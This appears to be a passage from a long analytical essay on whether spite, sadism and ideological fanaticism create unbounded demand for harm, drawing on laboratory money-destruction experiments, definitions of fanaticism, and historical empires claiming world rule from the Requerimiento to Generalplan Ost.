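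The desire to get ahead of others is unusually difficult to rule out as a motive for destroying their money. Someone who spends 20 cents to destroy another person's euro ends up 80 cents better off relative to that person. This relative gain disappears only when destruction costs as much as the damage, and Jeon and Mago found just one experiment with that price, by Müller and colleagues (2022). When the experimenters described the money as the group's common property, people destroyed almost none of it. The description may have mattered more than the price, but the result provides no evidence that people would pay as much to hurt someone as the victim loses.

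The Tilburg experiment also provides some evidence against the motive of getting ahead. Students who had earned little and could expect to be poorer than their partner did not destroy significantly more than the others.

Zizzo and Oswald found plenty of evidence that people destroy others' money to correct an unfair advantage. People destroyed the richest players' money most. Participants who had received no gifts targeted money given to others far more than money others had won by betting. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) found that people with a stronger preference for equality were also more willing to punish those who took advantage of a group, and suggested that a single disposition might explain both. A sense of justice can therefore lead people to reduce a stranger's income, even when nobody benefits. Jeon and Mago describe a recent example in which people paid to reduce the earnings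 of others who had used AI language models to do a task.

Some participants may have destroyed money out of fear rather than spite. One of Zizzo and Oswald's lucky participants expected the others to burn their money, and explained, "So I fried them first". In Abbink and Herrmann's game, 56.3% of those who destroyed money when the loss could be blamed on chance expected the other person to do the same to them. The remaining 43.7% were about 11% of all participants, so roughly that share destroyed money without expecting the other person to destroy theirs.

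A cleaner test gives only one person the power to destroy other people's money. Zizzo, in *Fear the Evil Eye*, came close to this by letting everyone choose and then carrying out the choice of one person picked at random, who therefore could not also be a victim. Almost 50% of participants still chose to destroy money, but many of them may have been trying to make incomes more equal.

Far fewer people harm others when inequality and fear are absent. Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago (2026) gave more than 400 Americans the chance to reduce a stranger's income at no cost, and about 11% did so when they knew nothing about the stranger. Kessler and colleagues (2012) found that 15.5% did so in a similar game. Simunovic and colleagues (2013) found that only 4% struck when the other person could not, compared with about half when both could.

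Abbink and de Haan (2014) ran a game with much more severe harm, in which a player could pay to destroy all of a partner's earnings and reduce what the partner could earn later. When both players had this power, the destruction rate was 77.8%. When only one had it, nobody used it. Across these experiments, between 0% and about 15% of people harmed a defenceless stranger for no apparent reason, and the rate was lowest in the game with the most severe harm.

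Hatred of a group can make people more destructive toward its members. In the 2026 American experiment, both Republicans and Democrats destroyed more once they knew the other person's politics. Bauer and colleagues (2018) found that adolescents in eastern Slovakia were more than twice as likely to copy a peer's destructive choice if the victim belonged to the Roma minority. When their peers behaved peacefully, the discrimination almost disappeared. Arbitrary groups created by an experimenter produced no such effect.

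People are also more destructive in groups. In the experiments in *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer et al.), which had more than 10,000 participants in total, roughly 4% of people chose to destroy when deciding alone, compared with 13% in a group. Jeon and Mago attribute this mainly to diffused responsibility, because the effect shrank when people had to justify their choices or others could observe them. A cruel project may therefore need fewer cruel people than one would guess from how people behave alone.

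### Punishing people who cooperate

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that some people punish those who contribute most to a group. This is stranger than punishing those who live off others' efforts, which most people accept to some degree. The study involved 1,120 students in 16 cities, who played in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total while the contributor lost 0.6. After seeing what everyone had contributed, members could pay to punish one another, and each token they spent took three from the person punished.

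Students in all 16 cities punished low contributors to a fairly similar extent. The cities differed far more in how much students punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had. This antisocial punishment was lowest in Boston and highest in Muscat and Athens. In some cities students punished generous members as harshly as selfish ones. Antisocial punishment reduced cooperation. Students contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens. Across the cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90.

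Revenge is the most likely motive. Punishment was anonymous, but a selfish member could guess that it came from a generous one, and students punished generous members more after being punished themselves in the previous round. Herrmann and colleagues also mention a taste for dominance and resentment of do-gooders who make others look bad. Punishment could satisfy a taste for dominance because each token spent on it moved the punisher two tokens ahead relative to the victim. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these motives, but the link with earlier punishment counts against pure enjoyment of harm as the main explanation.

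Antisocial punishment was harsher in places where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and benefit fraud. The study compared only 16 groups of students, so this pattern could reflect many other differences between the countries. Still, students playing the same game at the same prices varied enormously between cities in how much they hurt helpful strangers, and the share of people who are born sadists probably doesn't vary that much. This kind of spite seems to depend heavily on what people have learned to expect from one another.

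### Boredom, demand and disbelief

In a simple destruction game, destroying money is the only interesting thing to do, so some participants may do it just to have something to do. Müller and colleagues found less destruction when people had another activity available. Other participants may assume they are supposed to destroy money because the experimenter gave them the option, which psychologists call a demand effect. Abbink and Sadrieh tried to prevent both problems by making destruction a small part of a long, paid job in which participants rated advertisements.

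Boredom could account for some of the destruction in versions of a game where people can hide, without any pleasure in harm. Karakostas and colleagues argue that a wish to do something can't explain differences between versions, such as the much higher rate of destruction when people can hide. But a bored person might also hold back when the victim could identify them. A better reply is that Sadrieh and Schröder (2016) tried to control for the wish to do something and still found antisocial behaviour.

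An experiment by Vorlaufer (2019) with 480 people in rural Namibia provides evidence on demand effects, in this case whether people destroy money to please the experimenter. Participants destroyed money least often, at a rate of 15.8%, when they had to tell the experimenter what they had chosen, although a desire to please should have had the most influence then. The rate was 29.8% when they were anonymous only to the other participants, and 19.4% when they were also anonymous to the experimenter. This suggests that shame in front of the experimenter reduces destruction more than a desire to please increases it, but it's unclear why complete anonymity didn't produce the highest rate.

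In the pooled data, explicit pressure from an authority made people destroy more, but that finding comes from a single study.

### Sadism in the laboratory

Few of the money-game experiments measured players' personalities, and those that did gave mixed results. Raihani and Deutchman (2017) found more destruction among people with higher dark triad scores. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the destruction in their own game to a "pleasure of being nasty", but they did not ask the students whether they had enjoyed it.

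In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) looked at pleasure more directly. They asked 71 people to choose one of four unpleasant jobs. According to Medical Xpress (2013), 33.8% chose to clean toilets, 12.7% to take a pain tolerance test, 26.8% to help the experimenter kill bugs, and 26.8% to kill the bugs themselves in a grinder. The grinder had a hidden safeguard, so no bugs died.

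The people who chose to kill insects had the highest sadism scores, even after the researchers controlled for fear of bugs, sensitivity to disgust and the other dark traits. Among those who killed, the more sadistic ones reported more pleasure. Only about 19 people chose to kill, so the estimates must be imprecise. Killing an insect quickly is also very different from wanting a person to suffer.

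In the second study in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, participants could blast an innocent human opponent with white noise. According to Buckels's thesis, *The pleasures of hurting others*, psychopathy, narcissism, low empathy and sadism all predicted unprovoked aggression when it took no effort. The researchers then required participants to earn the chance to blast the opponent by completing a dull exercise, which the British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"* describes as crossing out letters in a Latin text. Only the sadists were willing to do this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* reports that they were also the only people with dark traits who turned up the noise when they realised the opponent wouldn't fight back.

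This is some of the best evidence that sadism differs from callousness in behavior as well as in questionnaire answers. Callous people may hurt someone when it takes no effort, but sadists will work for the chance to do it. However, the work was only a few minutes of tedium, and the very rich might give up almost nothing to cause even large harms. If so, callous people could cause them too, and more people might be willing to do harm than there are sadists.

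Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) tested the link between sadism and aggression in eight studies with 2,255 participants. More sadistic people were more aggressive, both towards people who had provoked them and towards people who had not. They felt more pleasure during the aggression if they believed the victim was suffering, but their mood got worse afterwards. This drop in mood might discourage sadists from repeating the aggression or lead them to look for another victim, but a brief laboratory session can't show which happens.

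Psychologists doing this research routinely deceive participants, whereas the economics studies that Karakostas and colleagues pooled had to use real money and no deception. In a later experiment that PsyPost describes, people again put bugs into a fake grinder, and the victim of the noise was an actor in a pre-recorded video. Participants who saw through the deception knew they were hurting no one. Sadists who care whether suffering is real would then have less reason to take part, so disbelief could make sadism look weaker than it is, but it could also make playful or curious people look cruel.

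### Whether harm grows with means

A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose a spiteful person values their own money minus s times the other person's money, and pays a price p for each unit destroyed. The person starts with W, the victim starts with Y, and the person destroys D:

U = (W − p·D) − s·(Y − D) = W − s·Y + (s − p)·D

Each unit destroyed changes the person's utility by s − p. They destroy nothing if s is smaller than p, but if s is larger, they keep destroying until the victim has nothing left or they run out of money. With s = 0.3 and Abbink and Herrmann's price of 0.2, each unit destroyed brings the same net gain of 0.1, so the demand is unbounded. A person with 10 units of money can destroy 50, and a person with 1,000 can destroy 5,000, if the victims have that much.

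Alternatively, each further unit of damage may give the person less pleasure. If they value their own money plus k·ln(1 + D), where D is the number of units destroyed, an extra unit adds k/(1 + D). They stop when this equals the price per unit, p, which happens at D = k/p − 1. With k = 2 and p = 0.2, they stop after destroying 9 units at a cost of 1.8, however rich they are.

This limit assumes that each extra unit of money is always worth the same to its owner, which is reasonable in a laboratory but doubtful for a trillionaire. If both pleasures instead have diminishing returns, the person might value 9·ln(c) + ln(1 + D), where c is what they spend on themselves. As with the two logarithms in the satiation argument, they would spend close to a fixed share of their budget on harm, here about 10%. The table gives the amount destroyed in each case at a price of 0.2, assuming there is always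 enough to destroy.

| Budget W | Constant spite (s = 0.3) | Fading enjoyment, money keeps its value | Fading enjoyment, money loses its value too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 9 | 499 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 9 | about 500,000 |

Harm therefore stays small only if the enjoyment of it fades faster than the value of money does, or stops completely at some point.

The model of constant spite fits the experimental results poorly. If the 62.5% of Zizzo and Oswald's participants who burned other players' money had each burned all they could, a player facing three others would have had about a 95% chance of losing everything. Nearly anyone could have afforded this at the lower prices, but the average loss was 48.7%.

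The Tilburg students could destroy money at no cost to themselves, so anyone whose spite stayed constant, however slight, should have destroyed the full 80 cents. When they thought they could hide what they did, they destroyed an average of 20.4% of the maximum across all decisions. They destroyed something in 39.4% of those decisions, which works out to about 41 cents each time. Some may have held back because very heavy losses would have exposed them, but many seem to have been satisfied after destroying about half.

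Evidence on prices supports the same conclusion. Zizzo and Oswald found no link between the price of burning other people's money and whether people burned any at all. The average amount burned was about £5.64 at prices up to 10p, with no clear change between 2p and 10p, and about £3.15 at 25p. If people had wanted to do as much damage as possible, they should have burned much more at 2p than at 10p. They behaved more as if they wanted a certain amount of levelling or revenge and would pay any reasonable price for it.

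In *Fear the Evil Eye*, too, the amount burned fell by a smaller proportion than the price rose, up to a price of about 0.22. Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed somewhat less often when it cost them anything, at least in the money-burning and joy-of-destruction games. They couldn't test whether the size of the cost mattered because the games differed too much.

Zizzo and Oswald found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much money people had and how much they burned. In the hidden version of the Tilburg game, students who had rated one, two or three advertisements destroyed about 14, 22 and 13 cents on average, and the differences were not statistically significant. If a taste for harm grew steadily with wealth, the first experiment should have shown some upward trend, since burning cost money there. The lack of a trend in the second is less informative because destruction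 was free, so having less money did not limit how much students could destroy.

Higher stakes might change people's behaviour. Masclet and Rebière (2023) compared real with hypothetical money and found that people destroyed slightly less when the money was real, but responded to prices and inequality in the same way. Zizzo and Oswald accept that people might become sensitive to price if more money were at stake, but they doubt it because people in bargaining experiments behave in much the same way with large sums as with small ones. However, even the large sums in those experiments are tiny compared with a fortune.

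These experiments are very weak evidence about how people with vast wealth would behave. At the highest price, the average participant in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment gave up about 79p to burn other people's money. The favoured players had about twice as much as the others, and the best-paid students in Tilburg earned three times as much in a round as the worst-paid. These differences are too small to show whether someone who became millions of times richer would spend the same amount on harming others, the same share of their wealth, or all of it. The victims also lost only money, usually a few pounds, so we can learn little from the results about how much pain anyone would pay to inflict.

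Averages would in any case miss the people who matter most. If one person in a thousand had an unbounded taste for cruelty, an experiment with 116 participants would have only about an 11% chance of including one. The 95 pooled studies, with some 24,000 participants, would include about 24, but a game that let each participant destroy at most a few euros could not distinguish them from anyone else who destroyed the maximum.

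## What separates fanaticism from strong moral conviction

People can hurt others out of conviction, without enjoying it as sadists do. Some will give up their comfort or their lives for the cause, which selfish people rarely do. But the reformers who fought slavery also had strong convictions, as do altruists who would use a galaxy's resources to help as many people as possible. A useful account of fanaticism has to distinguish dangerous believers from other people who care a great deal about something.

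### The three-part account

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the 2026 essay by Althaus and co-authors, describes three features that reinforce one another:

- Dogmatic certainty. Fanatics trust an authority that they think cannot err, such as a holy book, a leader or a party, and they regard doubt as evil as well as mistaken. A slogan of the Khmer Rouge, the communists who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, claimed that their organisation could not make mistakes.
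- Division of people into good and evil camps. Fanatics are devoted to one camp and hate the other, which often grows to include people who disagree only about details. Stalin had followers of his rival Trotsky shot, and the jihadist group ISIS killed other Muslims for not being pious enough.
- Unconstrained violence. Fanatics think so much depends on victory that any means will do, and some come to see mercy as a vice. Robespierre said in 1794 that to forgive the oppressors of humanity was cruelty.

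Althaus and co-authors argue that the most dangerous fanatics have high levels of three traits: dogmatic certainty, hatred of an enemy camp, and willingness to use violence. A hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who adjusted his beliefs to the evidence, might eventually discover that he was wrong about race. Somebody who didn't hate an enemy camp would have no motive for mass harm. And hateful beliefs do little damage if the people who hold them won't use violence.

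A Nazi who was only 95% sure of his views could still kill many people before he changed his mind. His doubt matters more over long periods. If he had a 10% chance of abandoning his views each decade, he would have a 35% chance of still holding them after a century, but only about a 0.5% chance after 500 years. Someone so certain that no evidence could change his mind might hold the same views for as long as he lived, which could be a very long time.

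Mass harm does not always require hatred. King Leopold II's agents terrorised the Congo mainly for profit, as Althaus and co-authors acknowledge. But people who hurt others for profit are easier to pay off than people who think their victims are evil.

Martin Luther King is the essay's example of strong conviction without fanaticism. His views were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence. King must have had little doubt that segregation was wrong, so dogmatic certainty has to mean refusing to let any evidence or argument count, not just feeling sure. All three features of fanaticism come in degrees, and most people have a little of each.

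### Hare's fanatic

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare described a kind of fanatic whom the golden rule can't persuade. Hare thought that anyone who makes a moral judgement must accept it in all similar cases, including those in which they would be the victim. For example, if a Nazi who thinks that Jews ought to die learned from newly discovered records that he and his wife were the children of Jews, he would have to agree that he and his family ought to die. Hare expected nearly everyone to give up the judgement at this point, but he thought a true fanatic would agree, because he cares more about his ideal than about anybody's interests, including his own.

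Unlike ordinary sadists, fanatics would accept the suffering they want to inflict on others if they were in the victims' position. The same willingness makes some retributivists hard to argue with. Someone who thinks blasphemers deserve endless pain can sincerely say that he would deserve it too if he ever blasphemed.

Hare's fanatic would agree to die for an ideal, and a utilitarian may also agree to die if that would save five other people. But the utilitarian counts the victim's interests and concludes that other people's interests outweigh them, while the fanatic doesn't let anyone's interests count against the ideal.

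### Sacred values and fragile identities

Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant thought of fanatics as people who had an unshakeable commitment, refused to question it, and believed that something beyond reason, such as a revelation, had approved it. Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, objects that this describes many peaceful people. Pope Francis held that the revealed truths of the Catholic faith were not negotiable, but he also condemned violence and preached religious tolerance. Katsafanas calls such people true believers, and argues that fanatics have four features:

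1. They have at least one sacred value.
2. They need to treat it as sacred to hold their own identity together.
3. They think the value's standing is in danger if it is not widely accepted.
4. They identify with a group whose members share the value.

Katsafanas (2024), in *What's so bad about fanaticism?*, defines sacred values more precisely. People hold a value sacred if they think it wrong to trade it for any amount of an ordinary good, or even to consider doing so, and would keep the value whatever the arguments against it. Someone with an ordinary preference who values a shrine ten times as much as a bridge would give up the shrine for eleven bridges, but someone who holds the shrine sacred would not give it up for any number of bridges.

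In experiments with Israelis and Palestinians, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) found that material incentives increased violent opposition to compromise over sacred issues. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over its own sacred values. So people with sacred values may still make deals, but offering them wealth may be counterproductive.

Having sacred values doesn't by itself make people dangerous. The Amish live by theirs without much concern about whether outsiders accept them. Other people believe that dissent damages the value itself. Katsafanas gives the example of someone who opposes same-sex marriage because they think it will make traditional marriage less sacred, rather than less common. People who think this way can see mere disagreement as an attack on the value and, if their identity depends on that value, on themselves. Anders Breivik, who killed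 77 people in Norway in 2011, had written a 1,518-page manifesto about threats to his values from Islam, feminism and much else.

If this account is right, fragile values could create unbounded demand. Fanatics who felt threatened by the mere existence of unbelievers might not be able to leave them alone, even in another galaxy.

The account doesn't fit some cases, including the one Katsafanas describes at most length. Charles Freeman, a nineteenth-century farmer and mail carrier in Massachusetts, stabbed his young daughter to death because he believed God wanted a sacrifice. He expected her to rise on the third day, and when she didn't, he calmly explained that a "day" in scripture could be of any length. Freeman was dogmatic, but he doesn't seem to have hated anyone or thought other people's disbelief endangered his faith. He doesn't clearly count as a fanatic on the three-part account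 either.

The philosopher Tanesini agrees that fanatics see their values as at risk, but denies that fanaticism is necessarily a failure of reason. If that is correct, teaching people to reason better may not be enough to prevent fanaticism.

### Fanatics with good causes

John Brown wanted to end slavery in the United States. In 1856 he and his sons dragged five supporters of slavery from their houses and hacked them to death with swords. Three years later he led a raid on a federal armoury, hoping to start an uprising, and 18 people died. Brown was certain he was right, thought only blood could purge the country's crimes, and was willing to kill and to die. Although his cause was just, he seems to come close to meeting all three parts of the definition of fanaticism by Althaus and co-authors.

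The philosopher Quassim Cassam makes bad aims part of the definition of fanaticism. According to Katsafanas, Cassam's fanatics have "perverted ideals" and unwarranted contempt for other people's ideals. By this definition, no one can be a fanatic for a good cause. Katsafanas objects that two people could then differ only in their ideals, and only one would be a fanatic. It would be simpler to say that one of them had bad ideals.

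That seems right as a point about the word. But to predict what somebody would do with a star system, we need to know their ideals as well as their psychology.

Some writers think fanaticism can be good. Rousseau called it a grand and strong passion that could produce sublime virtues if people directed it better. The philosopher Heather Battaly, who treats fanaticism as a kind of obsession, thinks it can be a virtue in people fighting oppression. Katsafanas replies that these writers actually admire devotion, by which he means a commitment that no argument would dislodge. Devoted people can make great sacrifices without the fanatic's exaggerated sense of threat. They are also less likely than fanatics to turn on the people they meant to free, as the French revolutionaries did during the Terror.

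Fanatics may sometimes achieve things that devoted people can't. Katsafanas doubts this but doesn't rule it out. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wanted changes as sweeping as his fellow abolitionist John Brown did, but Cassam regards Garrison as a radical rather than a fanatic. Which of them did more to end slavery is a question for historians that a definition of fanaticism can't settle.

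### The costs of ordinary moral conviction

Strong moral convictions can make even people who aren't fanatics less tolerant. Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005) studied attitudes that people saw as matters of right and wrong, and controlled for how extreme, important and certain the attitudes were. People with stronger moral convictions were less willing to have someone who disagreed with them as a friend, or even as the owner of a shop they used. They also kept a greater physical distance from such people. In groups whose members disagreed, stronger moral conviction was associated with less goodwill and cooperation, and more difficulty finding a procedure to settle the dispute.

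Keeping one's distance from somebody is very different from wanting to destroy them. The study can't show how often ordinary intolerance turns into fanaticism, but it suggests that good people with strong convictions share some of fanatics' tendencies. A 2021 review by Skitka and colleagues also links moral conviction to benefits such as political participation and resistance to authorities, which could make it harder for fanatics to rule.

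### Altruists who always want more

Scope-sensitive altruists also want ever more resources, so unbounded demand is not enough to identify a dangerous actor. The table compares an idealised altruist of this kind with a fanatical retributivist.

| | Scope-sensitive altruist | Fanatical retributivist |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to evidence | Switches projects if another would help more | Treats doubt as betrayal |
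| Willingness to trade | Accepts any exchange that does more good overall | Won't exchange a sacred aim for ordinary goods |
| Limits on means | Vary with the person's other principles | None when dealing with the evil camp |
| What the aim does to others | Makes them better off | Requires victims |

The most important difference is probably the effect on others. An altruist who fails has usually just wasted resources, but a retributivist creates suffering by succeeding. But people can sincerely believe they are helping their victims. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to "redeem" humanity by killing people. In theory, someone who cared only about reducing suffering might want to end all life, although prominent people with similar views, such as Brian Tomasik, emphasise cooperation and compromise. It is therefore safer to ask whether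 the people affected would accept the altruist's plans than whether the altruist means well.

Altruists look most like fanatics when it comes to limits on means. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a magazine essay from 2021, makes this charge against longtermists, who think that what matters most is how our actions affect the very long-term future. The essay discusses a calculation by two of them, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, then reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves a million lives in expectation:

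10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶

An essay in Current Affairs warns that people who believe the stakes are this high may excuse atrocities, and says longtermism has "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". It also accuses longtermists of tolerating little dissent. Its author reports that longtermists pressured three colleagues into withdrawing from joint projects after the author published a critique.

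Most people never follow an abstract argument to a horrible conclusion, because they are too lazy, squeamish or inconsistent. Althaus and co-authors point out that fanatics lack this protection, since they take their ideas seriously and act on them. Scope-sensitive altruists may also lack some of this protection.

Utilitarians can reply that their own theory gives them reason to distrust such conclusions. Suppose that killing innocent people is really the best option in one in 100,000 situations in which someone considers it, and that careful reasoners wrongly conclude that it is best in one in 1,000. Someone who reaches that conclusion then has only about a 1% chance of being right. A utilitarian who understands this should follow a firm rule against such killing. This is a good reply, but it works only for people who can doubt themselves.

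Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who funded longtermist causes, is a real-life example of this concern. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that, with some caveats, he would keep accepting bets with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value on Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. Ten such bets would raise the expected value by 22% but leave only about a 0.1% chance that anything survived. In 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding his customers of billions of dollars. Other longtermists condemned the fraud, and it is hard to tell how much his philosophy contributed to it.

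Longtermists generally don't fit the three-part account. Many of them write at length about their own moral uncertainty and about compromise with people who disagree. Putting pressure on a critic's colleagues is a bad sign, but very far from treating all means as acceptable against an evil camp. Still, nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that a movement with such large aims will keep its doubts and scruples.

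### The other meaning of "fanaticism"

Decision theorists use "fanaticism" in a different sense. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson defends the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a guaranteed modest good if the outcome is good enough. For instance, somebody who maximises expected value would give up a sure way to save 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁵.

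People can hold this view without hating anyone or using violence. In one respect they are the opposite of ideological fanatics, because they act on possibilities they think will almost certainly not come true. But the two kinds of fanaticism can occur together. An inquisitor might think that even a tiny chance of saving souls from eternal torment justifies burning a heretic.

### Calm people and mass violence

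A Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology, commenting on the essay by Althaus and co-authors, objected that a focus on fanatics may lead people to neglect the danger from confident people who consider themselves reasonable. In 1965 and 1966, Indonesia's army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. At the time, the United States was presenting liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone. The commenter argued that an ideology can be most dangerous when people mistake it for neutral reason.

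Althaus replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely responsible, and that the United States had betrayed liberal principles rather than followed them. Another commenter pointed out that Marxists defend communism in the same way, by saying Stalin wasn't a proper communist. A third added that British officials had used liberal economic ideas to justify doing nothing about major famines in the empire.

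In his answer, Althaus said that liberal states have to hide such crimes from their own voters, and that a free press, courts and elections help to expose and correct them. Leninism, by contrast, gives all power to one party by design. This is a real difference, but it did little for the Indonesian victims, who couldn't vote in American elections. If we call a belief fanatical only after it has led to a massacre, our reasoning is also circular, and fanaticism will seem to explain every massacre. It would be fairer to judge people's certainty, hatred and attitude to violence from what they said and did beforehand.

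The officials who help with a massacre may not be fanatics. Some want a promotion, and others think they are just solving a technical problem. The three-part account is more useful for identifying people who want to do great harm than for identifying everyone who might help them.

### How people misuse the label

The word "fanatic" has been used for people with very different views. Luther used it for rebellious peasants and preachers, Kant for Taoists, and Nietzsche for Kant. In 1836 the American senator John C. Calhoun, who defended slavery, accused abolitionists of waging "a war of religious and political fanaticism". William Wilberforce, a leader of the British campaign against the slave trade, had already answered this charge in 1816, saying that if it was fanatical to feel for the sufferings of his fellow creatures, he was an incurable fanatic.

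Katsafanas writes that extreme fanatics see outsiders as people to deal with rather than reason with. People who label a whole movement fanatical may start to see and treat its members the same way. Althaus and co-authors warn against this, noting that many followers are ordinary people looking for meaning and that many can change.

Governments can misuse such labels more dangerously. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some political dissidents with "delusions of reformism" and confined them in hospitals. In 2017 Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as an extremist organisation, although they refuse to fight even as soldiers. Witnesses are often very sure of their beliefs and expect God to destroy the wicked, so a hostile official could easily argue that they are dogmatic and divide humanity into good and evil camps. Their rejection of violence clearly sets them apart from fanatics,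 but Russian law can classify a group as extremist even if it isn't violent.

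## Ideologies that claimed the whole world

Several empires and armed movements have claimed a right to rule everyone. They are useful evidence about unbounded demand because their leaders, unlike volunteers in an experiment, had armies to act on what they wanted. Historians can compare what these leaders wrote with what they did while winning, and ask what made them stop.

Some territorial aims have an end point. After German unification in 1871, the country's first chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, described it as satiated and spent much of the next two decades trying to prevent another big European war. Other aims grow with each success. In September 1938 Hitler called the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, his last territorial demand in Europe. He got it within days, and his troops occupied Prague less than six months later. Until then, many people had thought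 his demands were as limited as Bismarck's.

A claim to one particular place, such as Jerusalem, can still cause terrible wars, especially when two groups hold it sacred. But a claimant who wants only that place could in principle get it and stop.

### The Spanish Requerimiento

In 1513 Juan López de Palacios Rubios, a jurist on the Council of Castile, wrote the Requerimiento ("requirement"), a declaration for Spanish expeditions to read aloud to the people of the Americas. In it he claimed that God had put Saint Peter and his successors in charge of all humanity, and that a recent pope had given these lands to the Spanish crown. Listeners who accepted the Church as ruler of the whole world, and the crown as their sovereign, could keep their families and land and did not have to convert. He warned that the Spaniards would make war on any who refused and enslave them, and that the resulting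 deaths would be the listeners' own fault.

Palacios Rubios held that the pope had authority over everyone, but the Spanish crown claimed only part of the world. Spain and Portugal had agreed in 1494 to divide newly found lands along a line in the Atlantic. Spain could evidently accept a limit when a Christian rival of similar strength insisted on one.

Expeditions read the declaration in Spanish to people who could not understand it, and sometimes to empty villages. Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar who campaigned against the abuse of the Indians, wrote that he did not know whether to laugh or cry. Many of the conquerors probably saw the declaration as just legal cover for taking gold and labour.

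The crown did not always follow the pope either. When Paul III forbade the enslavement of the Indians in 1537 and threatened slavers with excommunication, the conquistadors complained, and Charles V pressed Paul to back down. Five years later Charles himself restricted forced labour, but he withdrew one of the main rules after settlers in Peru rebelled. Religion seems to have done more to justify what the settlers wanted than to restrain them.

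Some Spaniards challenged the doctrine. The theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that the pope had no power to give away other people's countries, and the crown abandoned the Requerimiento in 1556. But debt, distance and armed resistance, such as that of the Mapuche in southern Chile, probably did more to limit the empire. A medal of Philip II from the 1580s carried the motto "The world is not enough", but when Spaniards in Manila proposed conquering China that decade, he did not attempt it.

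### The Mongol claim to a mandate from heaven

Genghis Khan united the Mongol tribes in 1206. Historians disagree about whether he claimed the whole world, but his successors did. In 1246 his grandson Güyük replied to a letter from Pope Innocent IV by ordering him to come in person and submit. Güyük wrote that all lands from sunrise to sunset were already subject to him, and asked how anyone could have done this against God's will.

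Under this reasoning, ambition grows with success because each victory counts as further proof of a right to the next one. People who have never heard of the khan also count as rebels.

The Mongols killed enormous numbers of people in cities that resisted. Estimates of the deaths in their conquests, including later ones up to 1405, range from about 30 million to 57 million. Rulers who submitted had to pay tribute and supply troops, but their subjects could generally keep their religion, and the khans exempted several kinds of clergy from tax. The khans wanted everybody to obey them but cared much less about what people believed. A universal claim by rulers like these can be very dangerous to people who resist but fairly tolerable for many others.

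The Mongols stopped expanding because of defeats and family quarrels. After the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, his relatives fought over the succession, and the empire split into rival states. The Mamluks of Egypt beat a Mongol army at Ain Jalut in 1260, and two invasions of Japan failed. By 1262 Hülegü, whose army had destroyed Baghdad four years earlier, was asking the king of France for help against the Mamluks, though he still claimed universal rule.

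### Lebensraum and Generalplan Ost

In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler wrote that Germany needed Lebensraum, or living space, mainly in Russia and the countries on its borders. He claimed a particular region, but his reasons for claiming it had no obvious limit. He thought that peoples were always competing for land, and that a healthy people would grow and need more of it. A population that grows by 1% a year and needs land in proportion will need about 21,000 times as much land after a thousand years, which is how long the Nazis said their empire would last.

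Historians have long disagreed about how much of the world Hitler meant to dominate. Hugh Trevor-Roper thought he mainly wanted an empire in eastern Europe. Andreas Hillgruber argued that this empire was one stage in a plan that would end in a struggle with the United States for world power. Hitler wrote in 1928 about an eventual contest with America, but he never got far enough to act on the idea, so it is difficult to tell whether he seriously planned it.

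His plans for the east were much more definite. From 1941, SS officials worked on Generalplan Ost, a scheme to settle Germans in Poland, the Baltic countries, Belarus and Ukraine. One version involved removing about 31 million of their inhabitants over roughly 30 years, mostly to Siberia, where many would have died.

The Germans carried out little of the planned settlement but much of the killing. They murdered about six million Jews, and some three million Soviet prisoners of war died in German captivity, many from deliberate starvation. Around the Polish town of Zamość, they drove out some 100,000 people to make room for settlers, but they stopped the expulsions in 1943 as partisans fought back and the war turned against Germany. The regime kept fighting until the Allies had occupied most of the country.

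### World revolution and socialism in one country

Lenin and his colleagues expected the Russian revolution to spread and doubted that it could survive otherwise. In 1919 they founded the Communist International, which committed itself in 1920 to fighting for an international Soviet republic by all available means, including armed force. That summer, after driving back a Polish invasion, the Red Army marched on Warsaw. Lenin hoped to carry the revolution on to Germany, but the Poles defeated his army outside Warsaw.

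German communists failed to seize power in 1923, and in December 1924 Stalin began to argue that the Soviet Union could build socialism without revolutions elsewhere. His rival Trotsky rejected this idea of "socialism in one country". In 1936 Stalin told an American journalist that the supposed Soviet plan for world revolution was a misunderstanding, and in 1943 he dissolved the Communist International.

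Defeat can therefore shrink a universal aim, at least for a time. Stalin annexed the Baltic states in 1940 and imposed communist governments on much of eastern Europe after 1945, so he may only have been waiting for a better opportunity. He may also have wanted a buffer against another German invasion, and the two motives would have led him to do many of the same things.

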